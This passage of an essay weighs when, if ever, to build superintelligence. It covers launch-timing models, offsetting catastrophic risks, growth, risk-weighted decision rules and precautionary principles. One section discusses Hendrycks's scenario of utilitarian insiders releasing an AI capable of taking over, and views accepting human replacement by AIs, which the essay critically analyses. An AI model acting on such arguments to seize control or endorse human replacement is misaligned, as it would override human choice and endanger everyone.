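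Barnett's critics say that q is low, because each human generation passes on most of its values to the next and AIs may not share them. He answers that the AIs we build will learn from human data, and that we should suspend judgment because nobody knows whether their civilization would be better or worse than ours. But for an impartial utilitarian, this uncertainty is a reason to wait. People can hand the future over to AIs later, but human extermination can't be undone, and a year spent finding out would use up only a billionth of the future. Barnett can reply that 60 million people would also die during that year. That's true, but this argument rests on concern for existing people. If one gave little weight to future generations, it would work just as well even if AIs had no moral worth.

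### Do people at AI companies think this way?

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks argued that utilitarians inside AI companies endanger humanity. His 2023 paper with Mazeika and Woodside had warned that an AI built to maximize wellbeing might replace us with AIs that produce it more efficiently. He now worries that human employees could reason the same way.

Total utilitarians want the largest sum of welfare, whichever species has it. If AIs can feel pleasure, and can get more of it from each watt of power than we can, the sum is largest when they get the resources. Hendrycks cites a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such AIs "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%. He isn't reassured, because this suggests whom a utilitarian would sacrifice if no compromise were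 available. In the scenario he fears, the public votes to keep humans in control, but utilitarian employees think this wastes the future, so they release an AI capable of taking over. They could do this without wanting anyone to die, if they thought the risk of extinction was worth taking.

Hendrycks's evidence that such people exist is uneven. The only numbers are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. Critch guesses that one in ten AI professionals would accept our extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and one in twenty because they expect it to be better at surviving. Hendrycks doesn't explain how Critch arrived at these figures, and they cover the whole profession, not just the people who run the leading companies.

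The most explicit quotations come from people who value intelligence or progress more than welfare. The computer scientist Rich Sutton said that if humans were holding the universe back, their extinction "would be OK". Yet Hendrycks considers utilitarians the greater threat, because he thinks they are more common among AI leaders and sound kinder. His evidence about utilitarians is largely their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and leans strongly utilitarian. Anthropic's president, for example, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organizations and now works at the company. Such ties are good evidence that effective altruists have influence at Anthropic, but very little evidence of what anyone there thinks about extinction. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human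 extinction.

Hendrycks also quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". The quotation appears to come from *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), whose subtitle adds the condition "Once they're aligned, coherent, and well-tested." Hendrycks leaves out this condition, though it makes the proposal much less reckless. In the same week, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger warned that he put the risk of extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*

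So Hendrycks shows that some people in the field hold these views, but not that any of them is in a position to release a dangerous AI. Still, a rogue insider doesn't need many allies, and even a tenth of Critch's estimates would be a lot of people.

In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that effective altruists are "almost obsessively" worried about human extinction, but added that a utilitarian can have good reasons to keep humans in control, since AIs might feel nothing, suffer, or build a bad future. Another participant argued that anyone who wants a universe of flourishing AIs must first solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anybody's welfare. A third replied that it might look after its own welfare very well and still wipe us out. That is possible, but a utilitarian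 would need some reason to expect the AI to do well for itself before risking the future on it.

The first commenter also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because he dislikes where it leads. Slave owners would also have disliked being told to free their slaves. This is a fair criticism of his philosophy. But Hendrycks also objects that a small group would be gambling with everyone's lives against the public's wishes, and that objection holds even if the group's moral theory is correct. His remedy is harder to defend. He suggests that the government should block the influence of utilitarians inside the companies once AI can do most AI research. But he fears the unauthorized release of a dangerous system, and a government can forbid and guard against that without examining anyone's moral beliefs.

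In his essay, Hendrycks recommends Eigenism as an alternative to utilitarianism. On this theory, we should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are to us. He had introduced it in May 2026, in *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026), to work out what an AI has reason to care about when people can copy, pause or merge it. The theory permits parents to put their own children first, and he thinks it gives humanity good reason not to let AIs replace it. An earlier blog post, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, objects that on his own estimates you matter about 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger. Hendrycks calls those estimates illustrative, but a less extreme version would still give little weight to people we have little connection with. That presumably includes almost everyone who might live in the next billion years, so anyone who adopts Eigenism as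 a reason not to let AIs replace us also gives up most of Bostrom's reason for waiting.

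## Can other catastrophic risks offset the risk of a new technology?

Delaying superintelligence to make it safer leaves people exposed to other catastrophic risks. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom writes that without superintelligence we face "some level of ongoing existential risk", which he expects to increase as other powerful technologies appear. He thinks a superintelligence that shares our goals could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. A writer in Persuasion thinks AI looks much more likely to save us than to destroy us, given the real threats to humanity, from engineered viruses to asteroid strikes and runaway climate change.

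### Comparing dangers and removing them

Other catastrophic risks can offset the risk of a new technology only if the technology reduces them. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself this century, and a new technology adds an independent risk of 5%. If the technology doesn't affect the existing risk, the total rises to 14.5%. If it removes the existing risk on arrival, the total falls to 5%. The technology is half as dangerous as the status quo in both cases, so we can't decide whether to build it by comparing those two risks. Similarly, the 1-in-50-million bound that Kent thought too high for a particle collider is tiny next to the risk of nuclear war, but the risk of war doesn't offset the collider's risk, because a collider doesn't make war less likely.

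Comparisons are more useful for deciding which dangers to work on. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, complain that talk of extinction by AI distracts people from other existential risks, such as drug-resistant infections and nuclear weapons. They want us to ask how the big risks "compare, combine and rank relative to one another". That is sensible advice for dividing up money and attention, but ranking nuclear war above AI would not by itself justify adding the risk from AI to the risk of nuclear war.

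### When to launch

Whether other catastrophic risks can offset a new technology's risk depends on how long we would wait to launch it, because those risks add up during the wait, while we face the risk of the transition only once. In 2021 Damon Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off, which Bostrom summarizes in a footnote. In the model, the only goal is human survival, and launching superintelligence either permanently removes all other existential risks or kills everyone.

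Let b be the background risk per year and r the transition risk of a launch after t years. People survive the wait with probability e^(−bt), and the launch then succeeds with probability 1 − r, so

survival = e^(−bt) × (1 − r).

Safety work reduces r at a rate k. Another year of waiting therefore raises the chance of a successful launch by about k × r, which is a proportional gain of kr/(1 − r). The same year costs a fraction b of our chance of getting that far. Waiting pays until the gain has shrunk to the size of the loss, which happens when

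r/(1 − r) = b/k, or in other words when r = b/(b + k).

This is the same rule as in Bostrom's model of longer lives, except that the yearly risk of extinction replaces his 2.5% yearly risk of dying. Most estimates of extinction risk are far below 2.5% a year, so people who care only about humanity's survival should usually wait much longer.

Suppose launching a technology today carries a 10% risk, safety work reduces that risk by 5% a year, and the background risk from other catastrophes is 0.1% a year. People should wait 33 years, until the launch risk has fallen to about 2%. Humanity then has a 95% chance of surviving, compared with 90% if it launches today. If the background risk is 1% a year, people should launch at once, because the launch risk is already below the 17% at which waiting stops being worthwhile. Waiting 33 years would cut the chance of survival from 90% to 71%.

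The next table keeps the initial risk of 10% and gives the best wait, with the transition risk at launch in brackets.

| Background risk per year | Transition risk falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 231 years (1%) | 78 years (0.2%) | 26 years (0.05%) |
| 0.1% | 10 years (9%) | 33 years (2%) | 15 years (0.5%) |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | 4 years (5%) |

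Nobody knows which column describes our situation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* extends this kind of model to a regulator who must write the rules before learning how productive safety research is. In its main scenario, a lab that devotes all its computing power to safety research can halve the danger every 2.9 months. If the transition risk started at 10% and fell that fast, and the background risk was 0.1%, Binder's rule would imply waiting about two years, until the transition risk was below 0.04%. But the scenario relies on forecasters' judgments, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

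The background risk may also change. Suppose it stays at 0.1% a year for 20 years, then jumps to 1% a year because many people can by then make dangerous viruses. If safety improves by 5% a year, the best time to launch is just before the jump, when the transition risk has fallen to 3.7%. So if other technologies will make the world more dangerous, as Bostrom expects, that is a reason to have a safe system ready in time, but not necessarily to launch one now.

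Under this rule, the acceptable risk also depends on who is deciding. A government that fears destruction by its enemies, and cares only about its own survival, might put its own background risk at 1% a year when humanity's is 0.1%. It would launch at a transition risk of up to 17%, although waiting until 2% would be better for everyone else. Safety research could lead this government to launch earlier, by bringing the risk down to 17% sooner. In the model, that can't make things worse if the same government decides either way, since without the research it would still launch at 17%, only later. It could make things worse if the delay would have given a more careful country time to develop the technology first.

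### If the technology removes only part of the danger

Binder's model assumes that success ends all other existential risks. Suppose instead that superintelligence removes only a share s of the background risk, perhaps because it can stop engineered pandemics but not nuclear war. The rest of the background risk is there however soon we launch. The chance of surviving until some distant date H is then

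e^(−(1−s)bH) × e^(−sbt) × (1 − r).

The first factor doesn't depend on the launch date, so it can't affect the decision. The rest is Binder's formula with sb in place of b. With a background risk of 1% a year and the other numbers as before, a superintelligence that removed all of it would justify launching at once. If it removed half, people should wait two years. If it removed a tenth, they should wait 33 years, the same as if the background risk were 0.1% and superintelligence removed all of it.

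The technology might also add a yearly risk of its own. If that risk is larger than the yearly risk the technology removes, anyone who cares only about survival should never launch it, even if the launch itself carries no risk.

That possibility is realistic for AI, which may not arrive in a single launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of moving to a stronger model from the danger of using a model of a given strength. The second danger adds up every month, even if developers pause, so slower development can increase it. An AI that reliably prevented its successors and rivals from causing harm might end this danger, but it is an additional claim that success would produce such an AI.

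### How large are the other dangers?

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. They are his own judgments. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* collects several of them.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
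| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Everything except AI, combined | about 9% |
| AI | 10% |

Suppose we could either build superintelligence now or wait for a perfectly safe version at the end of the century. On Ord's figures, waiting would lower the chance of survival by at most 9 percentage points. So even if superintelligence removed every other danger today, building it now could be justified on survival grounds only if the transition risk were no more than 9%, or about 11% if the later system would still carry a 2% risk. Spread over a hundred years, 9% is just under 0.1% a year, and at 0.1% a year Binder's rule gave a wait of 33 years.

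Ord's 10% for AI is slightly above this limit, but the difference between 9% and 10% is not meaningful with such rough estimates. More importantly, his 10% already assumes a serious effort to make AI safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 at more like 50%, though that is also a guess. If the transition risk were 50%, protection from everything else on Ord's list would offset less than a fifth of it.

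The table also weakens the argument in Persuasion, which counts threats without accounting for how likely they are. Protection from asteroids could justify a transition risk of one in a million, but a 10% risk is 100,000 times larger. Protection from climate change could justify a risk of 0.1%. The dangers with their own rows in the table, apart from AI, add up to about 0.3%, so nearly all of Ord's 9% comes from engineered pandemics and other new or unforeseen technologies. The case for an offset therefore depends on whether AI can protect us from those.

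Other forecasts imply a much lower limit. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an earlier version of Clancy's study of faster science, reports estimates of the total risk of extinction by 2100 from the forecasting tournament he used. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the domain experts at 6%, including the risk from AI. Extinction is a narrower category than Ord's existential catastrophe, but on the superforecasters' numbers, removing every danger other than AI would justify a transition risk of less than 1%.

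In a proposal for careful AI development, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that stayed at this cap for a year would create a risk of about 11%, more than Ord's estimate for everything except AI over a century. Such a cap could make sense for a few months if the alternative were worse, but protection from other dangers would be unlikely to offset the risk.

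### Can growth get us out of danger sooner?

Faster progress in general might also offset the risk, even without a superintelligence that deliberately protects us, by shortening the period in which we have dangerous technologies but poor defences. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, on his blog For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that halting growth would leave us at today's high level of risk until a nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe eventually doomed us.

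Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make this argument precise in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They assume that each level of technology carries its own yearly risk, so the total risk depends on how long we spend at each level. If the risk is 0.2% a year, a stretch that takes 50 years carries a total risk of about 10%, and getting through it in 25 years reduces that to about 5%. Faster progress helps even if it makes the next few years more dangerous, because we would have had to pass through those levels anyway. If no level of technology is ever safe enough, a catastrophe will eventually come at any speed, though faster growth may bring it sooner.

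They also give a reason to expect that risk will eventually fall. As in Jones's models, people value their lives more relative to extra consumption as they get richer, so they become willing to spend a larger share of income on safety. If the curvature of utility is above 1, yearly risk in their model rises and then falls towards zero as technology advances, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one of their examples, civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. If technology suddenly leaps ahead by ten years when the risk is 0.1% a year, that chance rises by roughly 0.7 percentage points.

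That is a modest gain, and it depends on three things that are doubtful for AI.

For this offset to work, the leap has to advance everything together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if only the dangerous technology speeds up, while safety measures improve independently, a large enough acceleration can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. AI might well speed up some kinds of research much more than others, and it wouldn't automatically speed up the political process of putting the results to use.

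The argument for speed also requires the danger to come from living with a technology rather than from introducing it. Suppose progress consists of 100 experiments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world. Running them all brings a total risk of about 10%, whether we take 50 years or 25. If hurried experiments are more dangerous, speed raises the total. Here the safest policy is to stop altogether. Good policy can still make speed the safer choice, because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for instance, protects us from every laboratory in the area. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk, the risk from introducing a technology, and most of the fear about superintelligence concerns its introduction.

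Finally, somebody has to choose roughly the right amount of safety spending. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, Carl Shulman objected that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, however rich they are. This is the most serious of the three problems, since the model has a single planner and no rivals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, but they think only a severe and lasting failure would do so.

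A participant in another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggested that people could also spend a larger share of the same income on safety. That would lower the peak of the risk curve without changing the rate of growth. The model allows this, and most people who work on existential risk are trying to do it.

In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. Their result is a good argument against stagnation, but it doesn't show that the 30% annual growth in some AI models would still be below that rate.

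### Why removing one danger may be worth little

Thorstad argues that removing one danger tends to be less valuable when humanity faces many others. Riley Harris explains the reasoning in a summary of Thorstad's paper.

In the simplest model, every century is equally valuable and has the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries, and removing all of the present century's risk raises the figure to five. If the risk is 2% per century, removing it for the present century raises the figure from 49 to 50. The gain is one century in both cases, but it takes a reduction of 20 percentage points in the first and only two in the second. Each percentage point removed is therefore worth ten times as much in the safer world, because the future it protects is longer.

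This gives some force to the argument that we already live with worse dangers, because a new risk then threatens a shorter future. But the shorter future also lowers the value of the protection the technology would bring. Suppose two separate dangers each carry a 10% risk per century. Humanity can then expect to complete about 4.3 more centuries. If AI permanently removes one danger, that number rises to nine, and if it removes both, the number has no limit. Most of the benefit comes from removing the last danger, so an AI that solved only one problem would provide a fairly small offset.

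Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if we live in a "time of perils", a short period of high risk followed by a very long period of very low risk. He doubts that we do, though he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it. His criticism of that argument concerned an earlier model of Aschenbrenner's, in which consumption drove the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model links risk to technology, and they believe it avoids that criticism. It is still open to Thorstad's other objections, that more spending on safety may not be enough and that real governments may not behave optimally.

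One reader of Harris's summary complained that Thorstad dealt with advanced AI only in a footnote, although it is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another replied that the idea of an AI that fixes everything forever is "severely unproven". Both are right, because a superintelligence that permanently ended nearly all existential risk would be the clearest way to get a very large offset, but it is also the part of the argument with the least evidence.

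In *Averting catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) give a different reason not to value protection against each danger separately. Preventing each of several catastrophes may be worth the cost on its own, even if preventing all of them is not. Suppose preventing each of five catastrophes costs a quarter of whatever income is left. Any one of these measures might be worth buying, but buying all five would leave us with 24% of our income. We therefore have to compare whole packages of measures.

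This can help the case for AI. If one technology could prevent all five catastrophes, we might accept a substantial transition risk to avoid funding separate protection against each. But it also means that we can't value AI's protection against pandemics, war and climate change separately and add up the results. AI's protection against pandemics, for example, is worth less if we already have good protection against them.

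### Cheaper protection

Superintelligence should get credit only for protection that we couldn't get more safely in another way. In the earlier example with a background risk of 1% a year, it was best to launch at once and accept a 10% chance of extinction. Now suppose better vaccines, disease monitoring and arms control could quickly cut the background risk to 0.1% a year. The best plan would then be to take those measures and wait 33 years before launching, which would raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 95%.

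Trammell and Aschenbrenner generally favour faster progress, but they also think that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. The writer in Persuasion asks whether we should give up AI that could develop a universal vaccine because we fear AI that could design a virus. But the article is a reply to a proposed treaty banning superintelligence, and such a treaty could still let scientists use narrower AI to design vaccines. The universal vaccine would count as an offset only if developing it required superintelligence.

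Some dangers may have no easy remedy. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers a future in which anybody could use synthetic biology to cause an existential catastrophe. Preventing that without superintelligence might require universal surveillance or much better cooperation between countries. If a superintelligence made surveillance unnecessary, that would count heavily in its favour. It might also spot dangers that nobody has thought of, which a programme targeted at known dangers can't do.

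### Does AI reduce the dangers it is supposed to remove?

AI can help people attack as well as defend. The *Persuasion* writer accepts that AI could help somebody design a deadly virus, but answers that this danger exists without AI too. It does, but the offset depends on how much AI changes the danger. If a model helps researchers design a virus or a vaccine in a test, the test shows that the model can do so. An offset requires the yearly risk to fall after both attackers and defenders have used the model, which is harder to measure.

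Defenders often need to do more than attackers. An attacker only has to release a virus, while defenders have to get a vaccine to billions of people. Software is more hopeful because defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, but a repair protects only the computers where it is installed.

The harm may also come years before the protection. Bostrom feared that systems slightly short of superintelligence would cause such early harm. Suppose these systems raise the background risk from 0.1% to 0.3% a year for the ten years before a superintelligence arrives. That lowers the chance of survival by about two percentage points, more than a fifth of the most the superintelligence could later raise it on Ord's figures.

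If earlier systems raise the background risk, Binder's rule can turn that damage into an argument for haste. Suppose the transition risk is 10% and falls by 5% a year. A rise in the background risk from 0.1% to 0.3% then shortens the best wait from 33 years to 11, and raises the transition risk people should accept from 2% to nearly 6%. Moving sooner is the correct response for people who can't reverse the increase. But developers who are still deciding whether to release the earlier systems can't count the increase in their favour, because their own decision would cause it, unless other developers would have caused it anyway. That claim about competitors needs its own evidence.

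## Should a gamble with extinction be judged by expected value?

Bostrom, Jones and Binder all judge a gamble by its average result, whether measured in years of life, welfare or chances of survival. Someone could accept their probabilities and their account of the stakes and still object to the averaging.

Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of doubling the value of everything we have and a 40% chance of destroying it all. If keeping what we have is worth 1, success is worth 2 and failure 0. The expected value of going ahead is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so someone who maximizes expected value should accept. If they win, they should accept the same gamble again with the doubled stakes, and so on. A plan to play ten rounds has an expected value of 6.2, but all of that value comes from the 0.6% chance that humanity survives every round and ends up with a world 1,024 times as good as ours.

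Most people would presumably refuse even the first round. They may be mistaken, but refusing also follows from some well-developed rules for choosing under risk.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends this kind of caution in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). She imagines someone choosing between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer is worth 1 to them, success as a musician 10, and failure at either 0. They have a 99% chance of succeeding in law and a 10% chance in music. The expected values are 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so music is slightly better by that measure. But they have only one life, and might reasonably prefer an almost certain decent career to a small chance of a wonderful one. Expected value leaves out how people trade safety against the chance of something great.

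Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility (REU). Start with the value of the worst outcome, because you will get at least that. Then, for each better outcome, add the improvement over the one below it, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u1 + r(p2) × (u2 − u1) + r(p3) × (u3 − u2) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. For a cautious person, r(p) is smaller than p, and Buchak often uses p² as an example. In the gamble above, the worst outcome is worth 0 and there is a 60% chance of gaining 2. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value is 0.6² × 2 = 0.72, which is less than 1, so a cautious person keeps what they have. With the same weights, the student should choose law even if success in music were worth 90.

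This differs from having curved utility. Someone with curved utility turns down the gamble because twice the consumption is worth less than twice as much to them. Buchak's cautious person refuses even though they agree that success is worth exactly twice the status quo.

Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ widely in how cautious they are, but only within limits. If the student had a 98% chance of succeeding in music, choosing law would be unreasonable. She guesses, though she calls this very speculative, that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, which corresponds roughly to r(p) = p^2.5. The table compares the break-even risks, with gains and losses in units of the status quo.

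| What success adds | What catastrophe takes away | Expected value | r(p) = p² | r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 29% | 24% |
| 34 | 1 | 97% | 83% | 76% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The most cautious of these rules lowers the break-even risk by at most a factor of 2.5, while a different description of the stakes can change it by a factor of 100. So a reasonable dislike of risk can decide close cases, but anyone who accepts that success is worth 35 times the status quo will still reach Bostrom's conclusion.

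Attitudes to risk matter most when a choice happens only once and the worst outcome is far worse than the others. Buchak compares a coin flip for ten dollars or nothing with a sure four dollars. People may disagree about a single flip, but almost everybody should prefer a long series of flips, because the average will be close to five dollars a flip. Gambles with extinction don't average out this way, because humanity can't make up for a loss with later wins.

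Buchak applies her rule to a simplified choice about climate policy. Unrestricted emissions bring a 5% chance of six degrees of warming, which is worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise give them a benefit of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance to 1% but gives up the benefit. For future people, unrestricted emissions have the higher expected value, −25 against −100. Under her rule with r(p) = p^2.5, the values are −764 and −248, so limiting emissions is better. She argues that we should use the cautious weights because we don't know how much risk future people would accept.

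### Maximin and unknown probabilities

A more extreme rule, maximin, chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Keeping what we have guarantees 1, while the gamble could leave us with 0, so maximin would rule out the gamble even if the chance of failure were one in a trillion. Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to how well things might go.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) gives an example of what maximin can recommend. One option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin picks the second option because its worst outcome is slightly less bad.

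But Sunstein rejects the standard complaint that only infinitely risk-averse people would follow maximin. His example includes the probabilities, but the case for maximin is strongest when nobody knows them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every possible event. Sunstein replies that we could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, even though dogs can face real uncertainty. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

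Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat every outcome as equally likely. For AI, that assumption would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if we distinguish only success from catastrophe, and at 33% if we add a third outcome in which little changes.

He concedes that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually place a probability within some range. That is probably true of AI too, and a range is enough to decide whenever the break-even risk lies outside it.

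### Bans and precautionary principles

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody may ever gamble with humanity's existence, because humanity has a duty to exist and no right to commit suicide. He allowed that a statesman might risk a nation's existence to avert a supreme evil, but not to win a better future. So for Jonas, the 60% chance of doubling what we have wouldn't count as a reason to gamble.

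In *The precautionary principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues defend a similar ban by treating ruin as an infinite harm that no benefit can outweigh. They are right that small risks add up if people keep taking them. But if ruin is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it has the same infinite expected harm as a 50% chance, so their theory gives no way to rank two options that both risk ruin.

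Without some threshold, such a ban would also forbid nearly everything. Häggström points out that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. The First World War, for example, began with wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo.

Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited rule in 2006, the core precautionary principle. As Sunstein recounts, Gardiner starts with a choice between two options whose probabilities are unknown. One gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Choosing the second is sensible because the extra $50 hardly matters compared with being shot. Gardiner generalizes from this example, using conditions that the political philosopher John Rawls set for following maximin:

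- We have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- We care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that we can hardly accept.

Gardiner says we should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that others also require the threat to be realistic, and that one of them calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that a handful of separate practices, like those in navigation, match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle.

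Sunstein worries that these conditions make the principle trivial. People should of course pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe, but real precautions are often expensive. Gardiner thought climate change met the condition about gains, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein replies that following maximin would require enormous immediate spending and would probably increase poverty and unemployment.

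He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we would lose by avoiding it. We can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. For instance, if two technologies bring similar benefits and only one could kill everybody, we should choose the other.

Sunstein's earlier proposal, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), recommends precautions against worst-case scenarios whenever catastrophe is possible. Two of his reasons are that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Both reasons concern mistakes people make when they weigh costs and benefits, so they are compatible with judging gambles by expected value. Broome (2013) explains in *A small chance of disaster* that expected utility theory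 can itself make a small chance of disaster the most important consideration, if the disaster is bad enough.

A stronger form of precaution, which requires regulation even without evidence that harm is likely, has a more basic problem. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that such a rule "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. For example, banning superintelligence might leave us without a defence against an engineered virus, so a rule against creating any risk to life would forbid the ban too. Gardiner's principle avoids much of this difficulty because it applies only to unacceptable outcomes, but it gives no clear answer if both building and banning could lead to one.

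### When every option risks disaster

The United States faced such a choice during the Cold War. It could keep its nuclear weapons and accept some chance of nuclear war, or give them up and accept a larger chance of a lesser disaster, Soviet domination. The philosopher Gregory Kavka thought that neither expected utility nor maximin suited this choice. People couldn't put reliable numbers on the probabilities or on how bad the disasters were, but they could still judge which disaster was more likely.

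Kavka proposed a disaster avoidance principle, under which we should choose the option with the lowest chance of disaster when the possible disasters are all extremely bad and roughly comparable. He concluded that nuclear deterrence was morally permissible.

McMahan (1986) used a different principle and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. This holds only if the increase in probability is not much larger than the decrease, and the policy has no other bad effects that outweigh its advantage. He therefore favoured unilateral nuclear disarmament by the United States, combined with a non-nuclear defence.

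The same disagreement can arise over AI. Suppose building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of extinction, while holding back carries a 12% chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity. If we look only at the chance of disaster, we should build it. McMahan's principle favours holding back, because the war is only slightly more likely than extinction and would be much less bad. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are 800 million if we build and 96 million if we don't, so McMahan's answer looks right.

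Kavka could reply that the two disasters in this example aren't comparable, so his principle doesn't apply. The principle is most convincing when every option risks the same disaster. If that disaster is extinction, following the principle means minimizing its total probability, which is also the goal in Binder's model. Maximin can't help us choose in that case, because every option has the same worst outcome.

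### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but the threat must also be realistic. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle obliges states under international law to regulate AI's extinction risk. They write that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, but general agreement that it isn't zero. That test is too weak, since the chance of causing a catastrophe by crossing the street isn't zero either. A 2022 survey gives them better evidence. In it, over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey doesn't measure how large the risk is, but the danger is hard to dismiss as fanciful when so many specialists take it seriously.

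AI also comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, because nobody has a reliable estimate. Sunstein notes that ignorance can be a reason to wait, since research may reveal an unknown probability. But waiting has downsides too, and calculating them often requires the same missing information.

However, the argument for precaution probably should not depend so heavily on ignorance of the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that an aversion to risk supports precaution better than an aversion to unknown probabilities does. If researchers proved that a new AI system had exactly a 10% chance of killing everyone, Gardiner's principle would no longer apply, because we would have a reliable probability, but the case for precaution would hardly be weaker.

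The condition that further gains matter little is the hardest one to meet in the case of AI. Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst case would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The money alone might not matter much, since in Jones's models with higher curvature of utility, extra money soon adds little to a rich person's life. But someone with a fatal disease cares a great deal about a cure. Gardiner's condition also assumes that the cautious option guarantees a tolerable minimum. It doesn't guarantee one for that person, or for humanity as a whole as long as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy it.

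How much we lose by being cautious also depends on which precaution we take. A permanent ban on superintelligence gives up all its benefits, while a ten-year delay gives up only what people would have gained in those ten years, and less than that if scientists can still use narrower AI.

Whether the condition is met for the choice between launching now and launching later also depends on who counts. It is almost perfectly met if future generations count equally, because a ten-year delay then loses almost nothing by comparison, but it isn't met if only people now alive count.

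Gardiner's principle therefore supports postponing superintelligence for people who take the long view. It supports giving up superintelligence forever only for people who think it is already good enough for human life to continue roughly as it is for as long as possible. That view is coherent, but people who hope for much longer or better lives don't share it, and the principle gives them no reason to.

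### Tiny chances of vast value

Expected value has a different problem when the probability is tiny and the prize is enormous. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Then he offers 100 years at about 99.8%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night.

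Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory about the value of such gambles must have at least one of these unattractive features:

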